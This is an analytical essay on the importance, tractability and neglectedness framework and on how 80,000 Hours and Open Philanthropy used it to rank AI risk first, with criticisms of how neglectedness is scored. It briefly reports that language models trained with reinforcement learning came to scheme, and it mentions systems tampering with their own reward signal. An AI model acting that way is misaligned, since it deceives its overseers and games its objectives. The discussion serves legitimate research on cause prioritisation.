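# The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework and its use in ranking AI risk

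## Where the framework came from and how it put AI risk first

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is a method for comparing problems to decide where one more dollar, or one more year of someone's work, would do the most good. Its users estimate three things about each problem: how much good solving it completely would do (importance, or scale), how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability, or solvability), and how few resources already go to it (neglectedness). The framework comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Since 2016, some of the movement's leading organisations have used it to argue that the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI deserves far more attention than it gets.

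*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is the most detailed manual for the method. It gives two examples that show why estimating only one of the three factors is not enough. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so the next donor is less likely to find a gap worth filling. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and only a few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists believe it is very hard to prevent, which is one reason so few try.

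### From charities to causes

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the framework at GiveWell Labs, a branch that later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. An early GiveWell Labs post, later republished on Open Philanthropy's blog, complained that large foundations pick their causes by what moves the founder and only then bring in research and expert advice. GiveWell Labs guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from that unexamined choice. The post listed four marks of a good cause, which did not yet include tractability as a separate item: a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, a lack of people who could close the gap through markets or politics, a lack of other strong funders, and good results from the strong funders already there.

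*GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (Karnofsky, May 2012) reduced this to two criteria, potential impact and underinvestment by other philanthropists. Karnofsky wrote that he knew of no established philanthropist who compared causes in that way. His provisional priorities were global health and nutrition, scientific research, reform of the incentives in academic research, and global catastrophic risks, and he did not mention AI. Of the 82 foundations his team had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other catastrophic risk apart from climate change.

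A year later, *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) included all three factors. It proposed asking about each cause what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who else is working on it, and looking for causes where philanthropic money is scarce relative to importance and tractability. This was a rough filter, since a first look at a cause took about 20 hours and Karnofsky attached no numbers to the criteria.

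Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a formal version of the framework in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, introduced the three factors to general readers in his book *Doing Good Better* (2015). 80,000 Hours published its own scoring system in 2016 and rewrote it in February 2017, drawing on Cotton-Barratt's work to give the scores a proper mathematical basis.

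### The three fractions

80,000 Hours defines the factors so that they multiply to the quantity a donor wants to know:

- Scale is the good done for each percentage point of the problem that people solve.
- Solvability is how many percentage points they solve for each 1% rise in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar, or one more worker, raises those resources.

Each factor is a fraction. Multiplying them cancels the share of the problem solved and the percentage rise in resources, leaving good done per extra dollar. The neglectedness fraction is the inverse of current spending. One extra dollar raises the total by a fifty-millionth for a problem that receives $50 million a year, and by a thousandth of that for one that receives $50 billion.

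The cancelling is algebra, so it holds whatever the figures are. The estimates are claims about the world, above all the estimate of solvability, which 80,000 Hours measures as the share of the remaining problem that would be solved if direct effort doubled. Few people who use the framework are going to double a field's budget, so working out the value of an extra dollar requires an assumption about how returns change as funding grows. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources yields about the same additional benefit.

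Before the 2017 rewrite, solvability was a qualitative grade. The rewrite also restricted neglectedness to the money and staff deliberately devoted to a problem. Most progress against ageing, for instance, probably comes from general biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours accounts for such indirect effort under solvability rather than neglectedness, because doubling the deliberate effort will solve less of a problem if other people have already tried many of the promising approaches for other reasons. The estimates must all concern the same problem. Multiplying the scale of all risks from AI by the neglectedness of one research field within that area gives a meaningless result.

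### Scoring AI risk

Problems differ so much on these measures that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, which makes factory farming more than a thousand times as neglected. Two points on the scale represent a factor of ten. Users add the scores instead of multiplying the estimates, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The next dollar should do ten times as much good when spent on a problem with a total score of 24 as on one with a total of 22.

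| Score | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | Neglectedness: direct annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
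| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Extinction risk is only one of the measures of scale. A problem also scores 14 if solving it would save a billion years of healthy life each year, though 80,000 Hours says it is extremely uncertain how to convert between its measures.

The profile of AI risk that 80,000 Hours published in August 2022, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), contains most of the information needed to score AI. Its main concern is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. Hilton put the chance that AI causes one within 100 years at around 10%, so eliminating the risk scores 16. In 2020, about $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI. That is between the $10 million that scores 8 and the $100 million that scores 6, and on a logarithmic scale it scores 8 − 2 × log₁₀(5), or about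 6.6. (Hilton's count of roughly 300 people working directly on the problem would score about 7, but under the rubric users take the lower figure.) On solvability, Hilton says only that the problem is "moderately tractable". If doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk, a figure chosen purely for illustration, solvability scores 4 and the total is 26.6.

On 80,000 Hours' scale, a total score of 28 means that one extra person lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. A total of 26.6 is 1.4 points lower, which makes the effect about five times smaller, at 0.0002 percentage points, or one chance in 500,000. Calculating the effect without scores gives the same answer. A second $50 million a year would remove 1% of a 10% risk, which is 0.1 percentage points. The rubric treats one worker as equivalent to about $100,000 a year, so $50 million is equivalent to 500 people, and 0.1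 divided by 500 is 0.0002.

The key that equates a score of 26.6 with one chance in 500,000 also equates it with about 200,000 years of healthy life per extra worker per year, compared with 100 years (about two lives) for a problem that scores 20.

The total depends heavily on the assumed 1%. It would fall by two points if a doubling removed only 0.1% of the risk, and rise by two if it removed 10%. An earlier 80,000 Hours profile of AI by Robert Wiblin also supposed that a doubling would cut the risk by around 1%, and gave AI 15 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, or 27 in all. Wiblin put the risk of a serious catastrophe at between 1 and 10% and funding at $10 million a year. The fivefold rise in funding between the two profiles lowers AI's total by 1.4 points, and the higher estimate of the risk raises it by one.

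80,000 Hours does not want readers to take totals like these at face value. It is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when the gap is four points or more, a factor of 100, and it regards a gap of three or less as more of a close call. That standard is demanding for AI because estimates of the risk vary so widely. Hilton noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, and was open to either being right. The difference between 0.5% and 50% alone is four points.

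The scores also imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours does not believe the differences are that large. A very high score may contain an unnoticed mistake. The future is also so unpredictable that work on an apparently minor problem can turn out to matter a great deal, which limits how far ahead any problem can be. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* makes a smaller claim, that extra work on the top problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries.

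### Two decisions in 2016

Open Philanthropy came to prioritize AI risk through a written assessment rather than by adding up scores. In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky went through the three criteria and found the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

The importance came from what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated, with "moderate robustness", at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He expected most of the consequences to be good. He worried most about misuse by people seeking power and accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident especially likely, but the stakes seemed so much higher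 than those of any US policy issue his organisation had taken up that they more than made up for a tenfold discount.

On neglectedness, he pointed to a handful of organisations, most with ties to effective altruism and few with ties to mainstream AI research. Elon Musk, the one large private funder he knew of, was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and he had once taken seriously the argument that the systems of that day would be so different from current ones that early technical work would be irrelevant. He became less concerned for two reasons. If there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the argument was much weaker in that scenario, which was the one that mattered most. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that there were concrete problems to work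 on, such as making sure that a system that learns from rewards doesn't tamper with its own reward signal. And even if the early research proved useless, he thought grants could still help build a community of people able to do the later research.

Karnofsky was lukewarm on tractability. He saw real questions about whether there was work worth doing yet, but thought a reasonable amount of promise was enough given the other two factors. That reasoning is legitimate in a framework that multiplies its factors, since the product can still be large when one factor is middling and the others are huge. It is also the weakest point in the case, because if tractability is close to zero, the product is too, however large the stakes. He conceded that work on so distant a technology "could easily be futile".

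He also acknowledged that his views might owe too much to an echo chamber of close advisers and effective altruists, that publicity about the risks might provoke premature regulation, and that AI companies might end up doing all the necessary work anyway. To test the case, his team talked to 25 AI researchers and deliberately sought out sceptics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time that year, because few projects were ready to fund.

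80,000 Hours chose AI in the same year, after a longer search. According to its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the founders began in 2009 with global poverty, where they thought a person could do 100 times as much good as on social issues in a rich country. They then looked for problems that were even larger and more neglected. Factory farming affected far more individuals and received a thousandth of the funding. Future generations were more numerous still, and could neither vote nor buy anything. After accepting longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now, the founders focused on risks that could end civilisation. In 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go, they settled on AI as the technology most likely to transform civilisation.

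According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours concluded in 2016 from its baseline assumptions that AI risk was over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, the lowest-rated area on its list and the cause it had started from. A thousandfold difference is six points, well above the four-point bar. It is less clear how much of that gap would remain after accounting for the organisation's own scepticism about large gaps. A quiz on its website let readers change the assumptions and see how the ranking changed.

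### The ranking since 2025

AI has kept first place ever since, but the entry has changed. Until 2025 it was a single heading, "risks from artificial intelligence", and the profile behind it dealt mainly with AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In April 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can compete with people at nearly all intellectual work. Two months later it rearranged the list to match. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), it added a new entry near the top for the use of AI by small groups to seize power. It removed "meta" problems, such as building effective altruism and research into global priorities, because it had found them hard to rank against the problems they are meant to help solve. It also folded nuclear weapons into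 great power conflict and merged its separate categories into something closer to a single ranking.

The argument for the new entry relied heavily on neglectedness. 80,000 Hours was unsure how likely or how severe an AI-enabled power grab would be, but so few people were working on it that an extra person might do more good there than on AI takeover. In the same year, a profile of "power-seeking" AI replaced Hilton's broader article, as Qureshi explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (2025). By January 2026, the numbered list, as copied in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), had power-seeking AI, then extreme power concentration, then engineered pandemics. In September 2026, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* had the same order, with "loss of control" as the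 first heading and factory farming, global health and climate change further down.

The newer lists may add less to the case than they seem to. The 80,000 Hours manual warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining its scope. Splitting "risks from AI" into several entries has some of that effect, whatever the reasons for it. 80,000 Hours also no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its comparison of AI with malaria, for example, relies on new research about AI and mostly old research about malaria.

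The fullest recent statement of why AI comes first is *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, February 2026). Qureshi argues that growth has always depended on human labour, because societies could progress only as fast as people produced ideas and put them to use. AI that can do the most valuable intellectual work would remove that limit. Companies could run a great many copies of it and use them to improve AI itself, and a century of progress might then fit into a decade. Institutions that took about 50 years to get from the first scientific warnings about global warming to the Paris Agreement would have to cope with new weapons, new concentrations of power and systems they may not control, at about the same time. Qureshi thinks such a fast transformation is worth preparing for even if the chance of it is only 10%.

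The article gives no scores and treats the three factors very unevenly. Nearly all of the argument concerns scale. The case for neglectedness rests on an estimate that a few thousand people work on the most important risks, about as many as one large conservation charity employs. The main support for tractability is that people choose whether to build and deploy AI and so have some influence over how things go. This is true, but it is little evidence of what another year of work would achieve. The article answers Karnofsky's old reservation less fully than it was answered in 2016.

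80,000 Hours says its ranking depends on its expectation that AGI may come soon and change the world, its focus on catastrophic risks, its concern for all future generations, and its willingness to back work with very uncertain results. Without any of these, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. Concern for future people is less essential than the organisation's history would suggest, because a reader who cares only about people alive now but expects transformative AGI by around 2030 would plausibly still put AI and pandemics on top.

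## Why neglectedness counts, and whether it is counted twice

A small budget makes a problem a better use of the next dollar only if returns diminish, meaning that early money does more good than later money. Cotton-Barratt gives the most careful argument for diminishing returns in three essays from 2014, and also shows where the assumption fails.

### The chance that the next dollar solves it

Cotton-Barratt started with problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumed that each such problem is solved completely once total spending reaches some threshold, and that no part of it is solved before then.

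Since nobody knows the threshold, he spread his belief about it evenly over a logarithmic scale, up to some highest plausible cost y. The threshold is then as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, and every doubling of total spending has the same chance of success. But a dollar is a smaller part of a doubling when people have already spent a lot. If they have spent z without success, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is k/z. If the solution is certain to cost less than y, k is 1/ln(y/z), where ln is the natural logarithm.

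Suppose people have spent z = $10 million on a problem that will cost at most y = $1 billion to solve. Then ln(y/z) is about 4.6, and the next dollar has roughly one chance in 46 million of solving it. After $100 million without success, the chance is about one in 230 million. It falls fivefold rather than tenfold because the failures have also narrowed the range of costs that remain. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model with no upper limit on the cost, in which the chance is a constant divided by z. The 1/z in both models is the neglectedness factor.

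Most solvable research problems will eventually be solved by someone, so Cotton-Barratt defined the benefit, B, as only the value of having the solution a year sooner. The expected benefit of the next dollar is then kB/z, where B is the scale of the problem, 1/z its neglectedness and k its tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the framework that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were using informally, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust. That evidence is fairly weak, because the 1/z follows almost directly from spreading belief about the cost of a solution evenly over orders of magnitude. A funder who already knows roughly what a solution costs, as with buying a laptop for every child, has no reason to spread belief that way.

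For quick estimates he used a version that allows for other funders, on the assumption that their spending will not react to one's own. An extra dollar now brings the solution forward slightly, and the expected benefit per dollar is

pB / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

- p is the probability of a solution by the time total spending reaches y.
- B is the value of having the solution for one year.
- R(0) is what everyone together now spends on the problem in a year.
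- y/z is the upper limit y as a multiple of all spending to date.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times the total so far. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for every dollar. He thought this was high enough to suggest that the world may be investing far too little in fusion, and to justify a more careful calculation.

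The most speculative input, the spending needed for a 50% chance of success, has surprisingly little effect. If that chance required 10,000 times as much spending instead of 100 times, the benefit would fall from $22 to about $11, whereas a tenfold error in annual spending or in the value of fusion would change it tenfold. Cotton-Barratt therefore inferred that tractability varies less than the other two factors, usually by no more than a factor of ten or so.

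He made exceptions for two kinds of problem. Some are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, so p is close to zero. Others are certain to be hard and out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars, so the model does not apply yet. Karnofsky's old worry that early AI safety research would prove irrelevant treated it as a problem of the second kind. If he had been right, a small budget would not have been evidence of how much good more funding would do.

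### From one problem to a whole field

Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for causes that contain many problems, as most do. This is the doubling rule that 80,000 Hours also assumes. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable to solve. The first ten cost $10 million altogether, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Solving each group does as much good as solving the one before it, but costs ten times as much.

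The law requires difficulties to be spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, with little correlation between how hard a problem is and how much its solution is worth. It can hold even if funders choose badly. Cotton-Barratt compared funders who always pick the best remaining problem with uninformed funders who divide their money equally among all the problems. He found roughly logarithmic returns in both cases, though they diminished somewhat more slowly for the uninformed funders. In a spreadsheet model of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the law predicts that the value of an extra unit of resources halves between the 1,000th unit and the 2,000th. For the uninformed funders, it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

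The approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than the next best, since returns then jump when somebody makes it. AI safety would be such a field if a single reliable method of controlling advanced systems mattered more than everything else. In that situation, Cotton-Barratt advises returning to the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, where returns are logarithmic only in expectation.

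### How much depends on the shape of returns

If two causes are alike except that one has a tenth of the other's resources, and benefit is proportional to resources raised to the power b, then the good done by the next dollar is proportional to resources raised to the power b − 1. The next dollar therefore does 10^(1−b) times as much good in the cause with fewer resources.

| b | Returns | Next dollar in the smaller cause | Correct change in its solvability score |
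|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | logarithmic | 10 times as good | none |
| 0.5 | diminishing more slowly | 3.2 times as good | 1 point lower |
| 1 | constant | equally good | 2 points lower |
| 2 | increasing | 10 times worse | 4 points lower |

On 80,000 Hours' scale, the smaller cause gets two extra points for neglectedness in every row, because that score depends only on spending. The solvability score has to account for any departure from logarithmic returns, as the last column shows. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) defends the formal version on the grounds that multiplying the three fractions is the chain rule from calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape.

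That defence is correct, but it applies only to scorers who adjust solvability. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* (sbehmer, 2018) points out that 80,000 Hours had given nearly the same solvability score to every problem on its list. This amounts to assuming logarithmic returns, which can make a large difference. Global health receives about 6,000 times as much money as AI risk did in 2020, so under logarithmic returns AI risk gets a factor of about 6,000 for neglectedness. If both causes followed the same curve with b at 0.5, the factor would be about 77.

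There is little evidence about the true value of b. Firms in competitive markets tend to grow until their returns stop increasing, because a firm that could cut its costs by expanding would do so and undercut its rivals. sbehmer thought charities face much less of this pressure, because their donors rarely find out that a larger budget would make each dollar achieve more. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019), Broi likewise argued that effective altruists should not take the methodological assumption of diminishing returns for granted.

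A commenter on the 2018 essay replied that research shows diminishing returns across many fields. sbehmer answered that the evidence concerned percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors. Returns have therefore diminished if the good done is proportional to the number of doublings, but not if it is proportional to the number of transistors. Lives saved should clearly be counted in absolute numbers, but there is no agreed unit of progress for AI safety.

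### Scoring the same fact twice

Double counting is a separate mistake that can happen even when returns are exactly logarithmic. Suppose field A receives $100 million a year and field B receives $10 million, their problems are equally large, and doubling the effort would solve 1% of either problem. A scores 6 for neglectedness and B scores 8. Both score 4 for solvability, so B comes out two points ahead, which on this scale means ten times as good. This is correct, because solving 1% of the problem costs a tenth as much in B.

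Now suppose the scorer notices that the easiest work in B is still undone, sees that a dollar there therefore achieves ten times as much, and raises B's solvability to 6. B is now four points ahead, or 100 times as good, though nothing about the field has changed. That lead meets 80,000 Hours' four-point threshold, so this error alone could turn a close ranking into a confident one.

John Halstead, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argued in 2019 that the problem comes from how tractability is defined. If tractability means progress per dollar, then importance times tractability already gives the good done per dollar, and neglectedness is redundant. If it means progress per percentage increase in resources, as 80,000 Hours defines it, the product of the three terms is correct, but anyone who can fill them all in already has an estimate of cost-effectiveness,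 and the framework was meant for people who lack one.

Halstead kept a looser version of the framework, in which tractability means progress per dollar and neglectedness is one of several things that affect it. Users first compare problems by their size relative to the resources they receive. They then judge whether differences in other factors that affect progress, such as political opposition, economic incentives and the need for coordination, are big enough to overturn the first ranking. Users don't add up scores, and many comparisons will stay unresolved. Halstead thought this was to be expected of a method meant for cases where information is scarce. For high-stakes decisions he wanted direct estimates of marginal cost-effectiveness.

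One of his examples came from the development economist Lant Pritchett. Employing every economist in the world from 1960 to 2010 would have cost about $300 billion, on generous assumptions. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output. If the profession did nothing except raise the chance of that change by four percentage points, it would have returned about $1.87 per dollar, more than the $1.72 from a well-tested anti-poverty programme. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how large the problem of poverty is or how many people work on it.

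It does need a known success with a known value, and nobody can yet point to an averted AI catastrophe. A commenter on Halstead's post gave technical AI safety research as a case where the separate terms help. The commenter would struggle to estimate how much good $1,000 would do in that field, or to check someone else's estimate, but felt at least somewhat more confident about how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it a doubling of effort would solve, and how much people were spending. Another reader doubted that this was any easier, because both methods require a guess at what it would cost to "solve" AI safety. That reader is right that the effect of doubling effort remains a guess. But anyone can look up the spending, and separate terms at least let two people who disagree find out which number they disagree about.

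Michael Plant, a philosopher whose Oxford thesis has a chapter on the framework, objected that one can divide up problems arbitrarily. Suppose it is equally cost-effective to help any poor person. Poverty as a whole receives a lot of money, but if we define a cause as helping one person who receives no aid, that cause is infinitely neglected. Halstead replied that this was an edge case, that other useful measures such as price elasticities also break down at extremes, and that comparing malaria with diabetes still makes sense.

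Plant's example is a bigger problem for Halstead's version than for the 80,000 Hours formula he was criticising. Halstead's first step ranks problems by size relative to resources, which puts the invented cause at the top. In 80,000 Hours' formula, if the person had received a single dollar, neglectedness would be enormous, but doubling that dollar would solve almost none of their poverty, so the two would cancel out. Scorers can still go wrong by measuring scale for a broad problem and spending for a narrow one. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations with the framework, lists this among its common errors.

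Plant's thesis chapter, *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, gives the three factors a more modest use. Any one of them can rule out a problem, because nobody can solve it, others will solve it anyway, or it is tiny. Choosing among the remaining problems requires comparing the best known solutions to each, so a problem may rank low only because nobody has found its best solution yet. Once it ranks low, people also stop looking for better solutions. Plant called this a "no shortcuts" approach.

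### Thresholds and untouched causes

*Against neglectedness* (Cooper, 2017) argued more directly against diminishing returns. Work on some problems brings its benefit only when it is complete, and Cooper's examples included eradicating a disease and getting "friendly AI" right. If the work takes a fixed number of hours, every hour is needed, and the last is worth no more than the first.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, made a related argument about charities that try to change institutions or customs. One farmer cannot lift a heavy rock but two can, so a farmer who judged future workers by the output of the first would never hire a second. Footbinding in China had lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Someone measuring results per dollar could have judged the years of campaigning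 before that point worthless.

Both arguments are strongest when people know roughly where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt's model also has an all-or-nothing threshold, but it still gives diminishing returns in expectation because nobody knows whether the threshold is $10 million or $10 billion. So Cooper's point doesn't by itself exclude AI safety from the framework. It would apply if researchers learned that a solution needed, say, ten more years of work by 5,000 people, but at present they don't know that.

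Cooper also questioned whether one worker or dollar can stand in for another. An entrepreneur would hardly treat a large injection of cash into an industry as a reason to stay out of it. In reply, 80,000 Hours suggested calculating a field's effective resources by multiplying the square root of its funding by the square root of its talent, so that money arriving without people could make an extra person more valuable. If the returns to those combined resources are logarithmic, the value of one more worker depends only on how many workers there already are, so someone choosing a career in AI safety should judge how neglected it is by its staff numbers alone. In a later reply, 80,000 Hours accepted that complications like these probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but did not think they reversed the order.

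At the other extreme, some causes have no one working on them. Saulius Šimčikas studied the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first saw the near-total lack of work on them as a point in their favour. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), he explained that it was also a drawback, because the first organisation has to gather the basic knowledge, train staff without mentors and win over donors who have never heard of the problem. Early funding may therefore achieve very little, while later funding achieves more.

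A commenter asked whether low solvability already covers this. Šimčikas agreed that the formula is true by definition, except when current resources are zero, because any increase is then an infinite percentage increase. But he found it easier to think directly about what he could do. Another commenter proposed measuring neglectedness for an investment of the size one has in mind. This seems the better fix, since a funder with $10 million, unlike a donor with $1,000, can pay the set-up costs and reach the productive part of the curve.

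### When an empty field is a warning

All of this assumes that other people's spending is fixed. In *The hidden zero problem*, Budolfson and Spears (2019) asked what happens if it changes in response to a donation. They split the good a donation does into three factors: good done per unit of a charity's activity, activity per dollar of its budget, and the change in its budget per dollar donated. The last factor may be zero. If a billionaire has promised to top up a charity's budget to $10 million, someone who gives $1,000 only saves the billionaire $1,000, however effective the charity is. Budolfson and Spears argued only that an ordinary donor may add nothing to the work of top-rated charities, not that those charities should close or do something else.

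The neglectedness fraction has the same weakness, because it assumes that an extra dollar raises the total by a dollar. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged this assumption and noted that new money might attract other funders or eventually drive them away. Displaced money may still do good elsewhere. When he estimated the value of the money that solving a problem frees for other funders, he suggested counting it at perhaps 80% if they would spend it almost as well. The billionaire's $1,000 should be treated similarly. The hidden zero matters most where one large funder decides how big a field should be and has nothing else good to fund.

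Other funders' choices are also evidence of how good a cause is. sbehmer imagined a world in which all donors share the same values, know the same facts and send their money where it does the most good. They would keep moving it until the next dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. Unfunded causes would then be worse than funded ones, so neglect would be a bad sign. If donors instead chose at random, diminishing returns alone would make neglected causes better on average.

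Real donors are somewhere in between, so neglect deserves some weight, but less than the rate of diminishing returns implies. Scoring importance and tractability separately does not fully solve the problem, because other funders may know something about either that the scorer doesn't. sbehmer therefore recommended looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, especially because they care less about the beneficiaries.

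Future generations' lack of votes and money is the right kind of reason for neglect, since it would hold whether or not work on their behalf was effective. It is harder to interpret why few mainstream AI researchers worked on AI safety in 2016, because they could judge better than donors whether early safety work could succeed. They might have stayed away because their careers rewarded other research, or because they saw nothing useful to do. Karnofsky's team found few strong sceptics among the people it interviewed, which favours the career explanation, but only weakly, since some of the people most likely to be sceptical declined to talk.

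## How large the stakes are, and whether one measure can rank them

The scale of AI risk is the estimated chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe multiplied by the estimated value of what humanity would lose. Users of the 80,000 Hours rubric enter only the chance, as a cut in extinction risk. That is enough for comparing AI with engineered pandemics, because extinction would be equally bad whatever caused it. To compare AI with malaria, they also need to know how many lives a percentage point of extinction risk is worth. People's estimates of that number differ by many more orders of magnitude than their estimates of the risk.

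### The size of the future

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known argument that the stakes are very large in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point then saves 100 million lives in expectation (on average across the possible outcomes). Settling space or running minds on computers would make the total far larger. Bostrom concluded that anyone who cares equally about all generations should put avoiding existential catastrophe first, a rule he called Maxipok.

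Later estimates of the future's size vary widely. The *Supplementary Materials* to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* summarise a report that estimates at least 100 trillion more lives if humanity stays on Earth, and around 10^30 on more speculative assumptions. 80,000 Hours' rubric implies a much lower value. It equates removing a 1% extinction risk with gaining a billion healthy years of life each year, or 100 billion over a century, whereas 1% of 100 trillion lives is a trillion whole lives.

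The usual objection to Bostrom's argument is that it gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous gains. In the earlier illustration, one extra worker lowered existential risk by one chance in 500,000. With 10^16 lives at stake, that worker saves 20 billion lives in expectation, and a worker a million times less effective still saves 20,000. Someone who accepts this has to prefer work that will almost certainly achieve nothing over work that reliably saves thousands of people. The argument also applies to anything that could end humanity, so ranking AI above pandemics or nuclear war depends on the probabilities.

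### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated those probabilities in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His figure for all risks together was 1 in 6. On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI scores about one point higher than pandemics and four points higher than nuclear war or climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord meant the numbers to show only the right order of magnitude.

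He based his figure for AI on roughly an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything within the century, and a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it did. Someone who now thinks such AI is nearly certain this century, but keeps the 1 in 5, would double the estimate, which adds only 0.6 points to the scale score. Changing the 1 in 5 could matter much more, and that number is also harder to defend.

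Ord used importance, tractability and neglectedness to choose among existential risks. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, he began by asking what mix of efforts would be ideal for the world as a whole. He then added a preference for risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. People can leave a distant risk to successors who will know more and have more resources. A slow risk leaves time to respond once it has begun, and a risk that is not sharp produces smaller disasters first, which serve as warnings.

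AI could meet all three conditions. The third assumes that people act on warnings, which Ord's later account of Covid gives reason to doubt. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he called the pandemic a warning shot but found that Britain and the US had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next one. If people respond so little to warnings, a risk that gives them may need early work almost as much as a sharp risk, which gives none.

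In the same talk Ord declined to give new numbers. He thought none of his old ones had changed much and that the picture for AI was mixed. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Language models had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values, so the remaining problem was making them care about those values. They were also not inherently agents pursuing goals. By 2025, however, reinforcement learning had led language models to seek goals and even to scheme, according to the summary of *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview with Ord.

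### What makes a change valuable

Extinction is the simplest case, because it is permanent. For other lasting changes, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, divide the value into three parts:

- Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time.
- Persistence is how long it lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time for which the action is responsible, because the world would not have been in that state anyway.

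The value of a change, compared with what would have happened otherwise, is its benefit per year multiplied by the number of years it lasts and by its contingency, the fraction of those years in which it would not have happened anyway. Suppose campaigners persuade the company that builds the first AGI to give it values that take animal suffering seriously. Let s be the benefit for each year those values guide the world, and suppose they last a million years. If people would have adopted the same values for 900,000 of those years without the campaign, contingency is 0.1 and the campaign's success is worth s × 1,000,000 × 0.1, or 100,000s. A law that did as much good each year, lasted 50 years and would otherwise have passed 25 years later has a contingency of 0.5 and is worth 25s.

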